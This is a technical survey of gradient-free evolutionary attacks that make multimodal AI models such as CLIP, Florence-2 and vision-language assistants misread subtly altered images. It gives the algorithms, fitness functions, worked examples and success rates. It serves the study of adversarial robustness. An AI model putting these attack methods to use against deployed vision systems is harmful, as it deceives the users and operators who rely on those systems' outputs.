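# Evolutionary Search for Adversarial Images Against Multimodal Models

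## Multimodal models, adversarial images and what an attacker can see

An adversarial image is an image altered so that a model misreads it. The change, or perturbation, is often too small for a person to notice. According to a taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, two research groups independently found in 2013 that they could compute such perturbations by gradient optimization. Early work concentrated on classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. Multimodal models, which process images and text together, have the same weakness. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) changed each pixel in a picture of a military tank by at most 5% of the brightness range, and the open model Granite-Vision then described the tank as an ambulance.

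Attackers look for perturbations in two main ways. A gradient-based attack uses the model's weights to compute how each pixel should change. A population search, such as an evolutionary algorithm, scores many altered copies of the image and builds new copies from the better ones, without needing gradients. The methods available to an attacker depend on what the model returns and how much of the model the attacker can inspect.

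### Scores, words and boxes

OpenAI's CLIP scores how well an image matches a caption. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Its image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into an embedding, a vector of numbers. For every batch of N pairs, training pulled the embeddings of the N true pairs together and pushed those of the N² − N false pairings apart.

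This training involves no list of classes, yet CLIP can classify. A user writes one caption per class ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and so on), and the text encoder embeds each of them. The image goes through the image encoder once. CLIP then compares the image embedding g(x) with each caption embedding f(c) by their cosine, which depends on the angle between the two vectors and not on their lengths:

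$$s(x,c)=\frac{g(x)\cdot f(c)}{\|g(x)\|\,\|f(c)\|}$$

A softmax converts the cosines into probabilities that sum to one. With the multiplier of 100 that appears in *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), the probability of class k is

$$p_k=\frac{e^{100\,s(x,c_k)}}{\sum_j e^{100\,s(x,c_j)}}$$

The multiplier matters a good deal to an attacker because the cosines lie close together. A perfect match would score 1, but *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) notes that even well-matched pairs reach only about 0.3. In its measurements, the Mona Lisa scored 0.32 with its own title and between 0.07 and 0.19 with the titles of nine other famous works. Suppose a picture scores 0.28 for "a photo of a dog" and 0.25 for "a photo of a cat", with no other classes in play. The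 softmax gives the dog about 95%. An attacker can reverse the answer by lowering the dog's cosine and raising the cat's by slightly more than 0.015 each. CLIP-based search engines use the same cosines to rank pictures by their similarity to the user's words.

Radford and colleagues built some of their image encoders as convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the picture, and others as vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image of height H and width W into N = HW/P² squares of P × P pixels. Papers call these squares patches, but this report calls them tiles to avoid confusion with adversarial patches, which are compact blocks of altered pixels. A 224 × 224 image yields 49 tiles at P = 32 and 196 at P = 16. The network flattens each tile, maps it to a vector, adds information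 about its position and then processes the tiles much as a language model processes words, with each tile's vector drawing on all the others in every layer. The placement of a perturbation matters somewhat because of the grid. Sixteen scattered pixels can disturb sixteen different tiles, while a 4 × 4 block touches four at most. Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024) designed the attacks in *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* to test which arrangement does more damage.

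Generative models take an image and a prompt, perhaps a question about the image, and return text. In the usual design, as Zini and colleagues describe it, a vision encoder turns the image into embeddings, a projection module maps these into the space that the language model uses for words, and the language model writes its answer from the projected image and the prompt. The encoder holds only 1.6% to 18% of the parameters in the four open models that Zini and colleagues attacked, but it is where a perturbation first takes effect. Jain, Arık and Thakur, in their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), observe that these encoders often inherit the weaknesses of the image models from which developers took them, and that the misleading features then spread to the later stages.

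Unified models return locations as well as descriptions. *Florence-2* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a Microsoft model that captions images, detects objects and locates them with a single set of weights. A text prompt selects the task. The output is always a sequence of tokens, the units in which language models read and write, and the model's vocabulary includes location tokens for 1,000 coordinate bins. To draw a box around a dog, the model outputs four of these tokens, two for the top left corner and two for the bottom right.

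These tasks all use the same vision encoder, so one perturbation may corrupt several outputs. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) use this to attack Florence-2 in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*. They alter the pixels of a single object until its features resemble those of another category, then check whether the caption, detected object, region label and predicted location all change to match.

### Goals, budgets and success rates

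An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the particular wrong answer that the attacker chose. Jain and colleagues write both as optimization problems. Let x be the original image, δ the perturbation, F the model and L a loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from a given answer. The untargeted attacker looks for

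$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(F(x+\delta),\,y_{\text{true}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$$

and the targeted attacker minimizes L(F(x + δ), y_target) under the same limit. The limit is the perturbation budget. Without it the problem would be trivial, since an attacker could replace the tank with a photograph of an ambulance.

The letter p stands for the way of measuring the change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the measures that most later work uses. L0 counts the altered pixels, and a pixel counts as altered if any of its three colour values differs. L-infinity is the greatest change to any single value:

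$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

An L0 budget of 16 lets an attacker change up to sixteen pixels to any colour. On a 224 × 224 input, that is about 0.03% of the area. An L-infinity budget, usually written epsilon, lets the attacker change every pixel, but only by a small amount. L0 perturbations tend to look like a few odd specks, while L-infinity perturbations tend to look like faint noise over the whole picture.

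Authors state epsilon on a scale from 0 to 1 or in steps of 1/255, the spacing of brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. Lin and colleagues allow 32/255, about an eighth of the full range. Zini and colleagues test 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, or roughly 13, 26 and 51 levels. They call their perturbations imperceptible, which is plausible at 13 levels but much less so at 51. Carlini and Wagner caution that no such distance measures human perception perfectly, so keeping a perturbation within the budget doesn't prove that nobody would notice it.

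The success rate is the share of test images on which the attack reaches its goal. Botocan and colleagues computed it from 100 images that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so that the model's ordinary mistakes would not count as successes. They drew a separate 100 for each model, and the models differ widely in accuracy. On a sample of 10,000 images, ResNet-50, a conventional classifier, was right on 81%, and GroupViT, a multimodal model, on only 32%. GroupViT's test images therefore came from the minority it could classify correctly, and a gap in success rate between two such models may partly reflect which images each was tested on.

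Measuring attacks on a model that answers in sentences requires a way to decide when an answer is wrong. Zini and colleagues asked each attacked model for a one-sentence description and had a separate language model judge whether two descriptions meant the same thing. At epsilon 0.05, their untargeted attacks succeeded on at least 93% of images for all four models. Targeted attacks at the same budget succeeded on 41% for Granite-Vision, 26% for FastVLM, 9% for Qwen2.5-VL and 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision. Untargeted rates are higher partly because an untargeted attack succeeds with any description judged different, even a vague or senseless one, while a targeted attack must make the model describe another image chosen at random. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the attack's goal, its budget and how success was judged.

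### Projected gradient descent

The standard gradient-based attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give it in one line:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, y for the correct answer and x^t for the image after t steps. The attacker uses the gradient ∇L to find whether raising each colour value of each pixel would raise or lower the loss. The attack keeps only the gradient's sign and moves each value by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The operator Π then brings the perturbation back into the allowed set S. For an L-infinity budget, this means clipping each value to within epsilon of the original. A targeted attack replaces y with the chosen answer and subtracts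 the step instead of adding it.

Each repetition is one gradient step, which requires a forward pass to compute the model's output and a backward pass to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels, by applying the chain rule back through the layers. PGD is stronger than an older attack, the fast gradient sign method, because it takes many smaller steps instead of a single step of size epsilon.

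### Three kinds of access

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's weights and can compute gradients. Lin and colleagues use this access to build adversarial images on Florence-2, whose weights are public. Zini and colleagues compute gradients through the vision encoder alone, so they do not need access to the language model behind it. They argue that an attacker could prepare an image on an open encoder and use it against any product built on the same one. NIST calls such intermediate cases gray-box, meaning that the attacker knows some parts of a system but not others.

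An attacker with score access sees only a model's numerical outputs, such as class probabilities or similarities. In the attack by Botocan and colleagues, the attacker submits an image to CLIP or a similar model and receives a probability for each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Each input and its answer count as one query, and the search may use up to 30,000 queries on a single image.

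Under text-only access, the attacker sees only the words the model returns, as when someone uploads the picture of the tank to a chat assistant and reads its one-sentence reply. The closest entry in NIST's taxonomy is the decision-based attack, in which the attacker learns the final label but no confidence score. A sentence gives the attacker more information than a label because it can be nearly right or half wrong, but the attacker must find a way to turn it into a number before a search can use it.

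Many papers describe both score access and text-only access as black-box. *When Alignment Fails* (2025), a study of models that control robots, extends the term to attackers who observe the robot's actions or trajectories. None of these attackers can see the model's internal gradients, but the amount of information they get per query varies enormously, which makes some attacks much harder than others.

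An attacker needs white-box access to compute gradients on the attacked model, because the backward pass uses the weights and the intermediate values of every layer it crosses. A score gives the loss at one point but not its gradient. An attacker could estimate the gradient by changing one value slightly at a time and querying again, but a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so a single estimate would take more than 150,000 queries. NIST lists several methods that need fewer queries, but they still produce only estimates. Even an estimate is hard to get with text-only access, because a tiny change to the image usually leaves the sentence unchanged. If the model picks its words partly at random, the sentence may also vary between queries on the same image.

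An attacker who can't get a model's gradients can use a transfer attack, which means building the adversarial image with gradients from an open model and then using it on the target, in the hope that both models make the same mistake. AttackVLM, a method that Zini and colleagues discuss, attacks generative models this way, using gradients from CLIP and the captioning model BLIP.

A population search can run under any of these conditions if the attacker can score each candidate, but it can take a lot of computation. Zini and colleagues used 50 gradient steps per image, while Botocan and colleagues allowed 30,000 queries, although the two attacks had different budgets and goals, and a query takes less computation than a gradient step. Some evidence suggests that extra candidates add little when gradients are available. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each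 of several small test images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They tested classifiers of handwritten digits and thumbnail photographs under an L-infinity budget. The search problem is different when the attacker can change only a few pixels, the model returns only sentences, or the attack must mislead four tasks at once. When a population is worth the computation remains an open question in each of these cases.

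## How population search works without gradients

A population search needs one number for each altered image, its fitness, which measures how close the image comes to fooling the model. An attacker with score access can calculate an image's fitness from the class probabilities the model returns for a single query. The methods differ mainly in how they build new images from the better ones and what they keep from one generation to the next.

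### Candidates, mutation, crossover and selection

A candidate, also called an agent, individual, genome or particle, is a list of numbers that describes one perturbation. The list may hold a value for every colour channel of every pixel, or just the position and colour of a single pixel. In *When Surfaces Lie* (2026), it instead holds a few parameters of a wrinkle pattern, which a program uses to warp the image. The attacker's choice of what the list holds matters because the search can only find perturbations that can be described this way.

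Mutation changes a candidate at random, crossover combines parts of two or more candidates into a new one, and selection determines which candidates remain for the next generation. The attack stops when a candidate fools the model or when the attacker runs out of queries.

Selection depends on the fitness. For an untargeted attack, Botocan and colleagues take the highest probability among the wrong classes and subtract the probability of the original class:

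$$\varphi_{\text{untargeted}}=\max_{i\neq \text{orig}}p_i-p_{\text{orig}}$$

For a targeted attack, they take the probability of the target class and subtract the highest probability among all the others:

$$\varphi_{\text{targeted}}=p_{\text{target}}-\max_{i\neq \text{target}}p_i$$

In both cases, a fitness above zero means the attack has succeeded. A simpler fitness function might use only the probability of the original class and reward any drop in it, but the lost probability may spread thinly over hundreds of wrong classes without bringing any of them close to becoming the model's prediction.

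### Differential evolution

Rainer Storn and Kenneth Price introduced differential evolution in the 1990s, and it is the method behind the best-known few-pixel attacks. It takes its mutations from the population itself. To make a new candidate v, it starts from one member and adds a scaled copy of the difference between two others:

$$v=x_{r1}+\beta\,(x_{r2}-x_{r3})$$

Here r1, r2 and r3 are different members picked at random, and β is a scale factor, usually between 0 and 1. Botocan and colleagues use a variant that always starts from the best member:

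$$v=x_{\text{best}}+\beta\,(x_{r1}-x_{r2})$$

The differences between members set the size of each search step. The members start far apart, so the steps are large at first. As the surviving members become more alike, the steps shrink without the attacker adjusting them.

Suppose the attacker may change one pixel of a 224 × 224 photograph of a dog. Each candidate is then five numbers (x, y, r, g, b), two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. The best member so far is (100, 60, 200, 30, 10), a red pixel. The search picks two others, (120, 80, 90, 200, 50) and (80, 40, 130, 100, 90), and uses Botocan and colleagues' scale factor of 0.55:

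$$\begin{aligned}v&=(100,60,200,30,10)+0.55\,(40,40,-40,100,-40)\\&=(100,60,200,30,10)+(22,22,-22,55,-22)\\&=(122,82,178,85,-12)\end{aligned}$$

A colour value cannot be negative, so the attack clips the last number to 0. The new pixel is brownish orange and lies 22 columns and 22 rows away from the old one.

The next step is crossover. The search makes one new candidate for each member of the population, and that member is the candidate's parent. In this example, the new candidate is (122, 82, 178, 85, 0) and its parent is (60, 150, 40, 90, 220), a blue pixel elsewhere in the picture. In the version that Botocan and colleagues print, the search starts at a random place in the list and copies the parent's values into the new candidate one at a time, with a 0.8 probability of continuing before each copy. If it copied the last two numbers, the child would be (122, 82, 178, 90, 220). One time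 in five it copies nothing and the child is the same as the new candidate, which is the case this example follows.

The attacker now sends the child's image to the model. With made-up probabilities, the scores might be:

| | Dog (original) | Cat (highest other) | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.21 − 0.62 = −0.41 |
| Child | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.35 − 0.48 = −0.13 |

The child has the higher fitness, so it replaces the parent. The model still answers "dog" because both fitness values are below zero, but the next generation starts from a higher fitness.

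The direction of the copying matters little for a list of five numbers but a lot for a longer one. Describing sixteen scattered pixels takes eighty numbers. At a crossover rate of 0.8, Botocan and colleagues' printed rule gives the child about four of the eighty from its parent and the rest from the mutation. The more usual form of this crossover copies a run of mutated values into the parent, which would change only about five numbers. Two attacks with the same crossover rate can therefore search in quite different ways.

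### Pairwise replacement and pooled selection

In the table, the child competed only with its own parent. This is pairwise replacement, the standard rule in differential evolution. The alternative is to pool all parents and children and keep the best. Botocan and colleagues rank 300 parents and 300 children together and keep the top 300.

Pairwise replacement and pooled selection can keep different candidates. Suppose the example also had a second parent with fitness −0.05, whose child scores −0.09. Pairwise replacement would keep the first child (−0.13) and the second parent, because each scored higher than the candidate it was paired with. Pooled selection would keep the second parent and the second child, which have the two highest scores, and would discard the first child with its orange pixel, even though it was a clear improvement on its parent.

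Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2018), in *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution*, prefer pairwise replacement because it preserves diversity. When all candidates compete together, they argue, a few of the best members and their offspring can take over within a few generations. The argument is especially strong for differential evolution, because the differences between near-identical candidates are close to zero and the search can no longer move far. Botocan and colleagues combine pooled selection with mutations that always start from the best member, both of which pull the population towards that member. This may save queries when the best member is close to success and waste them when it is stuck. They do not test pairwise replacement, so their results do not show which effect is stronger.

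### The one-pixel attack and what followed

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) made differential evolution widely known among researchers of adversarial images. Each candidate consisted of the five numbers described in the worked example. The search began with 400 candidates, drawing positions uniformly over the image and colours from a normal distribution around mid-grey, and produced 400 children per generation for up to 100 generations. It used a scale factor of 0.5, no crossover and pairwise replacement. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 thumbnails in ten classes, the fitness was the target class's probability. On ImageNet, it was the true class's probability, which the search tried to lower.

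Their paper gives the mutation formula with a plus sign between the last two members. This is almost certainly a misprint, since their 2018 paper has the same sign but describes the step as a difference. With a plus, the worked example would give a red value of 321, above the maximum of 255.

By altering one pixel, the attack changed the classification of 68.36% of the CIFAR-10 images to at least one target class, and of 16.04% of the ImageNet images. Both of these well-known figures need qualification. The CIFAR-10 figure is an average over three small networks, tested on a version of the test set from the competition site Kaggle. That version includes rotated and blurred images and some that already had random bad pixels, and the experiment also counted images that the networks had misclassified before the attack. On the original test set, with only correctly classified images, untargeted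 attacks succeeded on 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40% of images for the three networks. Su and colleagues had also made small changes to the networks and shortened some of the searches, so the cleaner images may not explain the whole drop. The ImageNet figure comes from 150 images and one old classifier, AlexNet. Its average confidence in its wrong answers was only 22.91%, as one would expect from a fitness function that rewards only lowering confidence in the true class.

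Su and colleagues also compared differential evolution with random one-pixel changes on the Kaggle images. Random changes fooled the three networks on 49.70%, 41.72% and 15.57% of images, against 68.71%, 72.85% and 63.53% for differential evolution. On the first network, random changes succeeded about 72% as often as the search. However, the description of this control is unclear, because Su and colleagues mention 100 random changes per image and, a paragraph later, the same 80,000 evaluations for both methods. If the random attack had only 100 tries, the comparison is weak evidence for the value of evolution.

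Later work changed nearly every part of the method. In their 2018 paper, Su and colleagues allowed five pixels instead of one and added a fitness term that penalizes strong colour changes, to make the altered pixels harder to see. They also tried crossovers that exchange only positions or only colours, so that a child might inherit a weak spot in the image from one candidate and an effective colour from another. With its best settings, the attack changed AlexNet's classification of 31.87% of ImageNet images, about twice the one-pixel rate.

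In *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su (2019) succeeded in 318 of 1,000 trials on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, counting only images that the network had classified correctly. When they moved a successful colour change to a random position, it rarely worked, but it tended to work on the eight neighbouring pixels. This helps explain why evolution can beat guessing. Adding a difference to a pixel's coordinates is useful only if nearby positions have related effects. Otherwise, finding one good position would not help to find a better one.

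The number of pixels need not be fixed either. In *On the Strengths of Pure Evolutionary Algorithms in Generating Adversarial Examples*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2023) let each candidate hold a list of pixels of any length. Each mutation adds pixels, deletes one, or changes their colours with the differential formula, each with probability one third. One version of the attack optimizes only the misclassification. The other also tries to keep the list short, and it returns a set of solutions that balance the two goals differently, such as one that causes a confident error with 80 altered pixels and another that causes a narrow error with 40. On the classifier VGG16, the first version changed 67 pixels on average and the second changed 54 but needed nearly three times as many generations.

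In *Multi-objective differential evolution in the generation of adversarial examples*, a follow-up with 150 images, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2024) compared one single-objective and four multi-objective versions of the search. The single-objective version was again the fastest, and the multi-objective version based on the NSGA-II algorithm consistently altered the fewest pixels. They also added a step after the search that moves the altered colours back towards the originals for as long as the model's answer stays wrong. This step improves the result with little extra computation, since an evolved perturbation often contains changes that don't help to fool the model.

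Botocan and colleagues applied the method to CLIP and similar models. They used the margin above as the fitness instead of a single probability, and they restricted the altered pixels to rows, columns, diagonals or blocks by storing only the first pixel's position.

### Genetic algorithms with real numbers

Genetic algorithms are older than differential evolution and mutate candidates with random noise instead of differences between population members. Early versions represented each candidate as a string of bits. Real-coded genetic algorithms work directly on decimal numbers, which suits pixel values better.

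The best-known example among adversarial attacks is GenAttack, which Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, built for targeted attacks with score access. Its candidates are perturbations of the whole image within an L-infinity budget ε. The attack begins with a small population, six in the main experiments, each a copy of the image with random noise between −ε and ε. The fitness of a candidate x is

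$$\varphi(x)=\log p_t(x)-\log\sum_{c\neq t}p_c(x)$$

where t is the target class. The logarithm makes early progress visible. If the target's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the raw probability has barely moved, but the fitness goes from −6.9 to −4.6.

Each generation then goes as follows. The best candidate passes unchanged into the next generation, a rule known as elitism. To fill the other places, the attack draws pairs of parents at random, with probabilities from a softmax of the fitness values:

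$$P(i)=\frac{e^{\varphi_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\varphi_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ controls how strongly the attack favours the leaders. At τ = 1, the candidate with fitness −4.6 is about ten times as likely to become a parent as the one with −6.9. For each pixel value, the child takes the number of one parent or the other. Mutation then adds noise to a random share ρ of the values, and clipping returns the result to the budget:

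$$x'_j=\Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x_j+B_j\,U_j\big),\qquad B_j\sim\text{Bernoulli}(\rho),\quad U_j\sim\mathcal U(-\alpha\epsilon,\alpha\epsilon)$$

On small images, Alzantot and colleagues set ρ to 0.05 and α to 1, so about one value in twenty changed, by up to the whole budget. On ImageNet, they started with ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.4 and cut both by 10% whenever the best fitness had not improved for 100 generations, with minimums of 0.1 for ρ and 0.15 for α. For ImageNet, they also evolved a smaller noise image and enlarged it to the size of the photograph, which left far fewer values to search.

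The paper's formula for the first parent's share of the child's values, φ₁/(φ₁ + φ₂), cannot be right. Both φ₁ and φ₂ are negative while the target's probability is below one half, which is the case for nearly the whole attack. Parents with φ values of −4.6 and −6.9 would therefore pass on 40% and 60%, so the worse parent would contribute more. The paper calls these shares "selection probabilities", so Alzantot and colleagues probably meant the softmax values. The released code is a better basis for reproducing the attack.

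GenAttack reached the chosen class on all of 1,000 handwritten digits, 96.5% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and all of 100 ImageNet images, the last two at ε = 0.05. ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient one coordinate at a time, used far more queries and succeeded on only 18% of the ImageNet images. The difference was larger against defences that process the image before classification. When the ImageNet model first reduced the number of colour levels, GenAttack succeeded on 95% and ZOO on 8%. With JPEG compression the rates were 89% and 0%, though GenAttack was allowed ε = 0.15 there, three times the usual limit. A likely reason is that both defences round away the very small changes ZOO uses to estimate the gradient, while GenAttack compares whole images that differ by much more.

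Some defences add randomness, so the same image gets a different score each time. Against these defences, Alzantot and colleagues averaged the scores from 32 queries for every candidate. Most population searches can handle noisy scores this way, but the total number of queries rises in proportion to the number averaged per candidate.

Lin and colleagues use a different real-coded genetic algorithm to attack Florence-2. It keeps the best third of the population and refills the rest with mutated and crossed copies of the survivors. With M as the mask, which is one inside the chosen object and zero elsewhere, mutation adds uniform noise of strength η:

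$$\delta'=\Pi_{\epsilon}\big((\delta+\zeta)\odot M\big),\qquad \zeta\sim\mathcal U(-\eta\epsilon,\eta\epsilon)$$

and crossover takes a weighted average of two survivors:

$$\delta'=\Pi_{\epsilon}\big((\lambda\,\delta_p+(1-\lambda)\,\delta_q)\odot M\big),\qquad \lambda\sim\mathcal U(0,1)$$

GenAttack's crossover takes each value whole from one parent, which avoids a drawback of averaging. If one parent raises a pixel by the full ε and the other lowers it by ε, averaging them leaves the pixel unchanged. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues observe in *Square Attack* (2019) that successful L-infinity perturbations usually push nearly every value to plus or minus ε. When the parents' values are at these extremes, GenAttack's crossover keeps the child's values there too, while averaging moves the child towards the original image.

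### Particle swarm optimization

In particle swarm optimization the candidates, called particles, do not have children. They move. Each particle i has a position x_i, a velocity v_i and a record b_i of the best position it has visited, and the whole swarm shares the best position g that any particle has found. In each generation every particle updates its velocity and takes a step:

$$v_i\leftarrow\omega v_i+c_1r_1(b_i-x_i)+c_2r_2(g-x_i),\qquad x_i\leftarrow x_i+v_i$$

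The first term keeps the particle moving in its old direction, the second pulls it towards the best position it has found, and the third pulls it towards the best position the swarm has found. The constants ω, c₁ and c₂ set the strengths of the three terms, and r₁ and r₂ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1.

A particle representing a one-pixel candidate has a red value of 100, with a velocity of 6. The red value is 110 at the particle's own best position and 140 at the swarm's. With ω = 0.7, both constants at 1.5, r₁ = 0.4 and r₂ = 0.2, the new velocity is 4.2 + 6 + 12 = 22.2, and the red value becomes 122.2. The particle makes this move even if its fitness falls. Selection applies only to the records of the best positions, which change when a particle finds a better one.

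*Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique* (2020) lists an attack by Mosli and colleagues among earlier uses of particle swarms against image models. Direct comparisons with other population methods are rare. Lin and colleagues made one by changing only the population method in their attack on Florence-2. The genetic algorithm misled the model on all four tasks at once for 44.3% of images, compared with 41.1% for the particle swarm and 39.1% for differential evolution. Their attack also computes gradients, though, which may hide larger differences between the three methods.

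### CMA-ES

CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, keeps no candidates from one generation to the next. It keeps a description of where good candidates lie, in the form of a normal distribution with mean m, step size σ and covariance matrix C. Each generation it draws λ new candidates:

$$x_i=m+\sigma z_i,\qquad z_i\sim\mathcal N(0,C)$$

The attacker scores them and ranks them by fitness. The new mean is a weighted average of the best μ, often half of the total, with the largest weights for the highest ranks:

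$$m\leftarrow\sum_{i=1}^{\mu}w_i\,x_{i:\lambda}$$

where x_{i:λ} is the candidate in place i. The covariance matrix then shifts towards the directions that led to good candidates:

$$C\leftarrow(1-c_1-c_\mu)\,C+c_1\,p\,p^{\top}+c_\mu\sum_{i=1}^{\mu}w_i\,z_{i:\lambda}z_{i:\lambda}^{\top}$$

Here p is a running average of the mean's recent moves, and c₁ and c_μ are small learning rates. The last update adjusts the step size:

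$$\sigma\leftarrow\sigma\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{c_\sigma}{d_\sigma}\Big(\frac{\|q\|}{\mathbb E\|\mathcal N(0,I)\|}-1\Big)\Big)$$

The vector q is a second running average of the moves, rescaled so that its length can be compared with that of a random vector. The constants c_σ and d_σ control how fast the step size changes. The steps grow when recent moves all point the same way, which makes q long, and shrink when the moves cancel out.

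The covariance matrix distinguishes CMA-ES. If the best candidates in a one-pixel attack tend to be both further right and redder, CMA-ES learns to change horizontal position and redness together. A genetic algorithm that mutates each number separately would have to find the combination by luck. Su and colleagues suggested in 2017 that CMA-ES might improve on their search.

The matrix has a row and a column for every number in the candidate, so it is manageable for five numbers but too large to use in practice for all the pixels of a photograph. Attackers who use CMA-ES on whole images therefore simplify the problem. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe an earlier attack that divides the perturbation into fixed squares and evolves one set of values per square. Some versions of CMA-ES keep only the diagonal of the matrix, which saves memory but loses the correlations between numbers.

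### Natural evolution strategies and gradient estimation

Natural evolution strategies, or NES, also draw a cloud of random candidates around a centre. They use the scores to estimate which way the fitness rises. A common form draws n random noise patterns u_i, tries each of them added to the current image x and subtracted from it, and computes

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\varphi(x+\sigma u_i)-\varphi(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

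If adding a pattern gives a fitness of −0.30 and subtracting it gives −0.40, the pattern enters the sum with a positive weight. If the two scores are equal, it contributes nothing. An attack can then take the same kind of step as PGD, with the estimate ĝ in place of the true gradient:

$$x\leftarrow\Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\hat g)\big)$$

*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses NES against models that make driving decisions. The paper calls the method gradient-free and notes that it works even when the attacker must extract the decision from the model's text. NES is gradient-free in the sense that it needs no white-box access, but it follows an estimated gradient and so shares some of the weaknesses of gradient-based attacks. It moves a single image along a single path. Where small changes have no effect on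 the score, the estimate is zero and the image stops moving unless the attacker increases σ.

In differential evolution and GenAttack, a candidate survives if it scores well. NES instead uses all its candidates, good and bad, to estimate the gradient at one point, then discards them. CMA-ES falls between the two: like NES, it keeps only a distribution, but it moves that distribution towards the best-ranked candidates without estimating a gradient. Because CMA-ES uses ranks, the scale of the fitness scores doesn't affect it, whereas one extreme score can dominate the estimate in NES.

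Some attacks combine evolutionary search with gradient estimation. BMI-FGSM, for example, uses differential evolution to estimate the signs of the gradient and then takes gradient-style steps. In 2023, Bartlett and colleagues compared it with their purely evolutionary attacks on VGG16, giving each method 20 candidates and 400 generations. BMI-FGSM succeeded at least once on 11 of 50 images, and the evolutionary attacks on all 50. The comparison was unfair to BMI-FGSM, which Bartlett and colleagues say normally needs hundreds of candidates and thousands of iterations. Its code also misclassified an unaltered photograph of a fox as a garbage truck, which they suspect was due to a fault in the image preparation. The result shows that the evolutionary attacks work with a small population, but it is weak evidence that estimating gradients is a worse approach.

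### Square Attack and random search

Square Attack uses no gradient, estimated or otherwise, and no population either. Andriushchenko and colleagues keep one altered image and try to improve it. They start by covering the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each colour channel shifted by plus or minus ε. At every step the attack picks a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, adds either 2ε or −2ε to the whole square. It then clips the result to the budget. A value that stood at −ε and receives 2ε flips to +ε, and a value already at +ε stays there. The attack queries the model once and keeps the change only if it lowers the loss:

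$$\hat x\leftarrow\begin{cases}\Pi_\epsilon(\hat x+\delta)&\text{if }L\big(\Pi_\epsilon(\hat x+\delta)\big)<L(\hat x)\\ \hat x&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The loss L is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. This is the margin from the worked example with the sign reversed. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, from about 50 pixels a side to about 3 on a 224 × 224 image, so the attack makes coarse changes first and fine corrections later.

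Square Attack uses random search, which builds on the best result so far. Random guessing, such as the control in the one-pixel experiment, instead draws every perturbation independently. Square Attack could be described as an evolutionary algorithm with a population of one, since it has both mutation and selection. But it cannot combine useful changes from two candidates, or continue from a second candidate when the first stops improving.

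For ordinary classifiers, the loss seems to be small. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on three ImageNet models at ε = 0.05, and Square Attack failed on at most 0.3% of images. Two attacks based on CMA-ES failed on up to 0.8% and 2.3%, and both needed more queries on average. Much of the advantage came from the shape of the changes. Square Attack needed more than four times as many queries when it altered the same number of pixels at scattered positions. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to the small square filters of convolutional networks, on which square changes have the greatest effect. A well-chosen mutation may therefore help more than a population, at least when the attacker can change every pixel and sees the scores.

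Lin and colleagues' attack on Florence-2 fits none of these categories. It uses a population, mutation, crossover and selection, but before each selection it computes the true gradient for every member and moves the member along it. Any success is therefore partly due to the gradient steps.

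## What a search costs: queries, gradient steps and the number of variables

Papers on adversarial images measure search effort in queries, gradient steps, generations or hours, and there is no fixed conversion between these units. The effort also depends on the number of variables. A gradient step gives the slope for every pixel value at once, while a search that uses only scores has to estimate those slopes, or proceed without them, one query at a time.

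### Queries, passes, hours and money

A forward pass runs the model once on one input. A query to CLIP takes one forward pass through the image encoder, because the embeddings of the class captions stay the same and the program can store them. A query to a model that writes sentences takes more passes, because the language model runs again for each token of the answer.

A gradient step adds a backward pass to the forward pass. The backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, or twice as much if the program also computes gradients for the weights, so the whole step takes about as much as two or three forward passes. It also needs memory to hold every layer's intermediate values. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the step gives 150,528 partial derivatives, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A query with score access gives the search only one fitness value, and a query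 that returns one of 1,000 labels gives at most ten bits of information.

For some targets, a gradient step may take less compute than a query. Zini and colleagues compute gradients through the vision encoder only, while a query runs the encoder and then the much larger language model.

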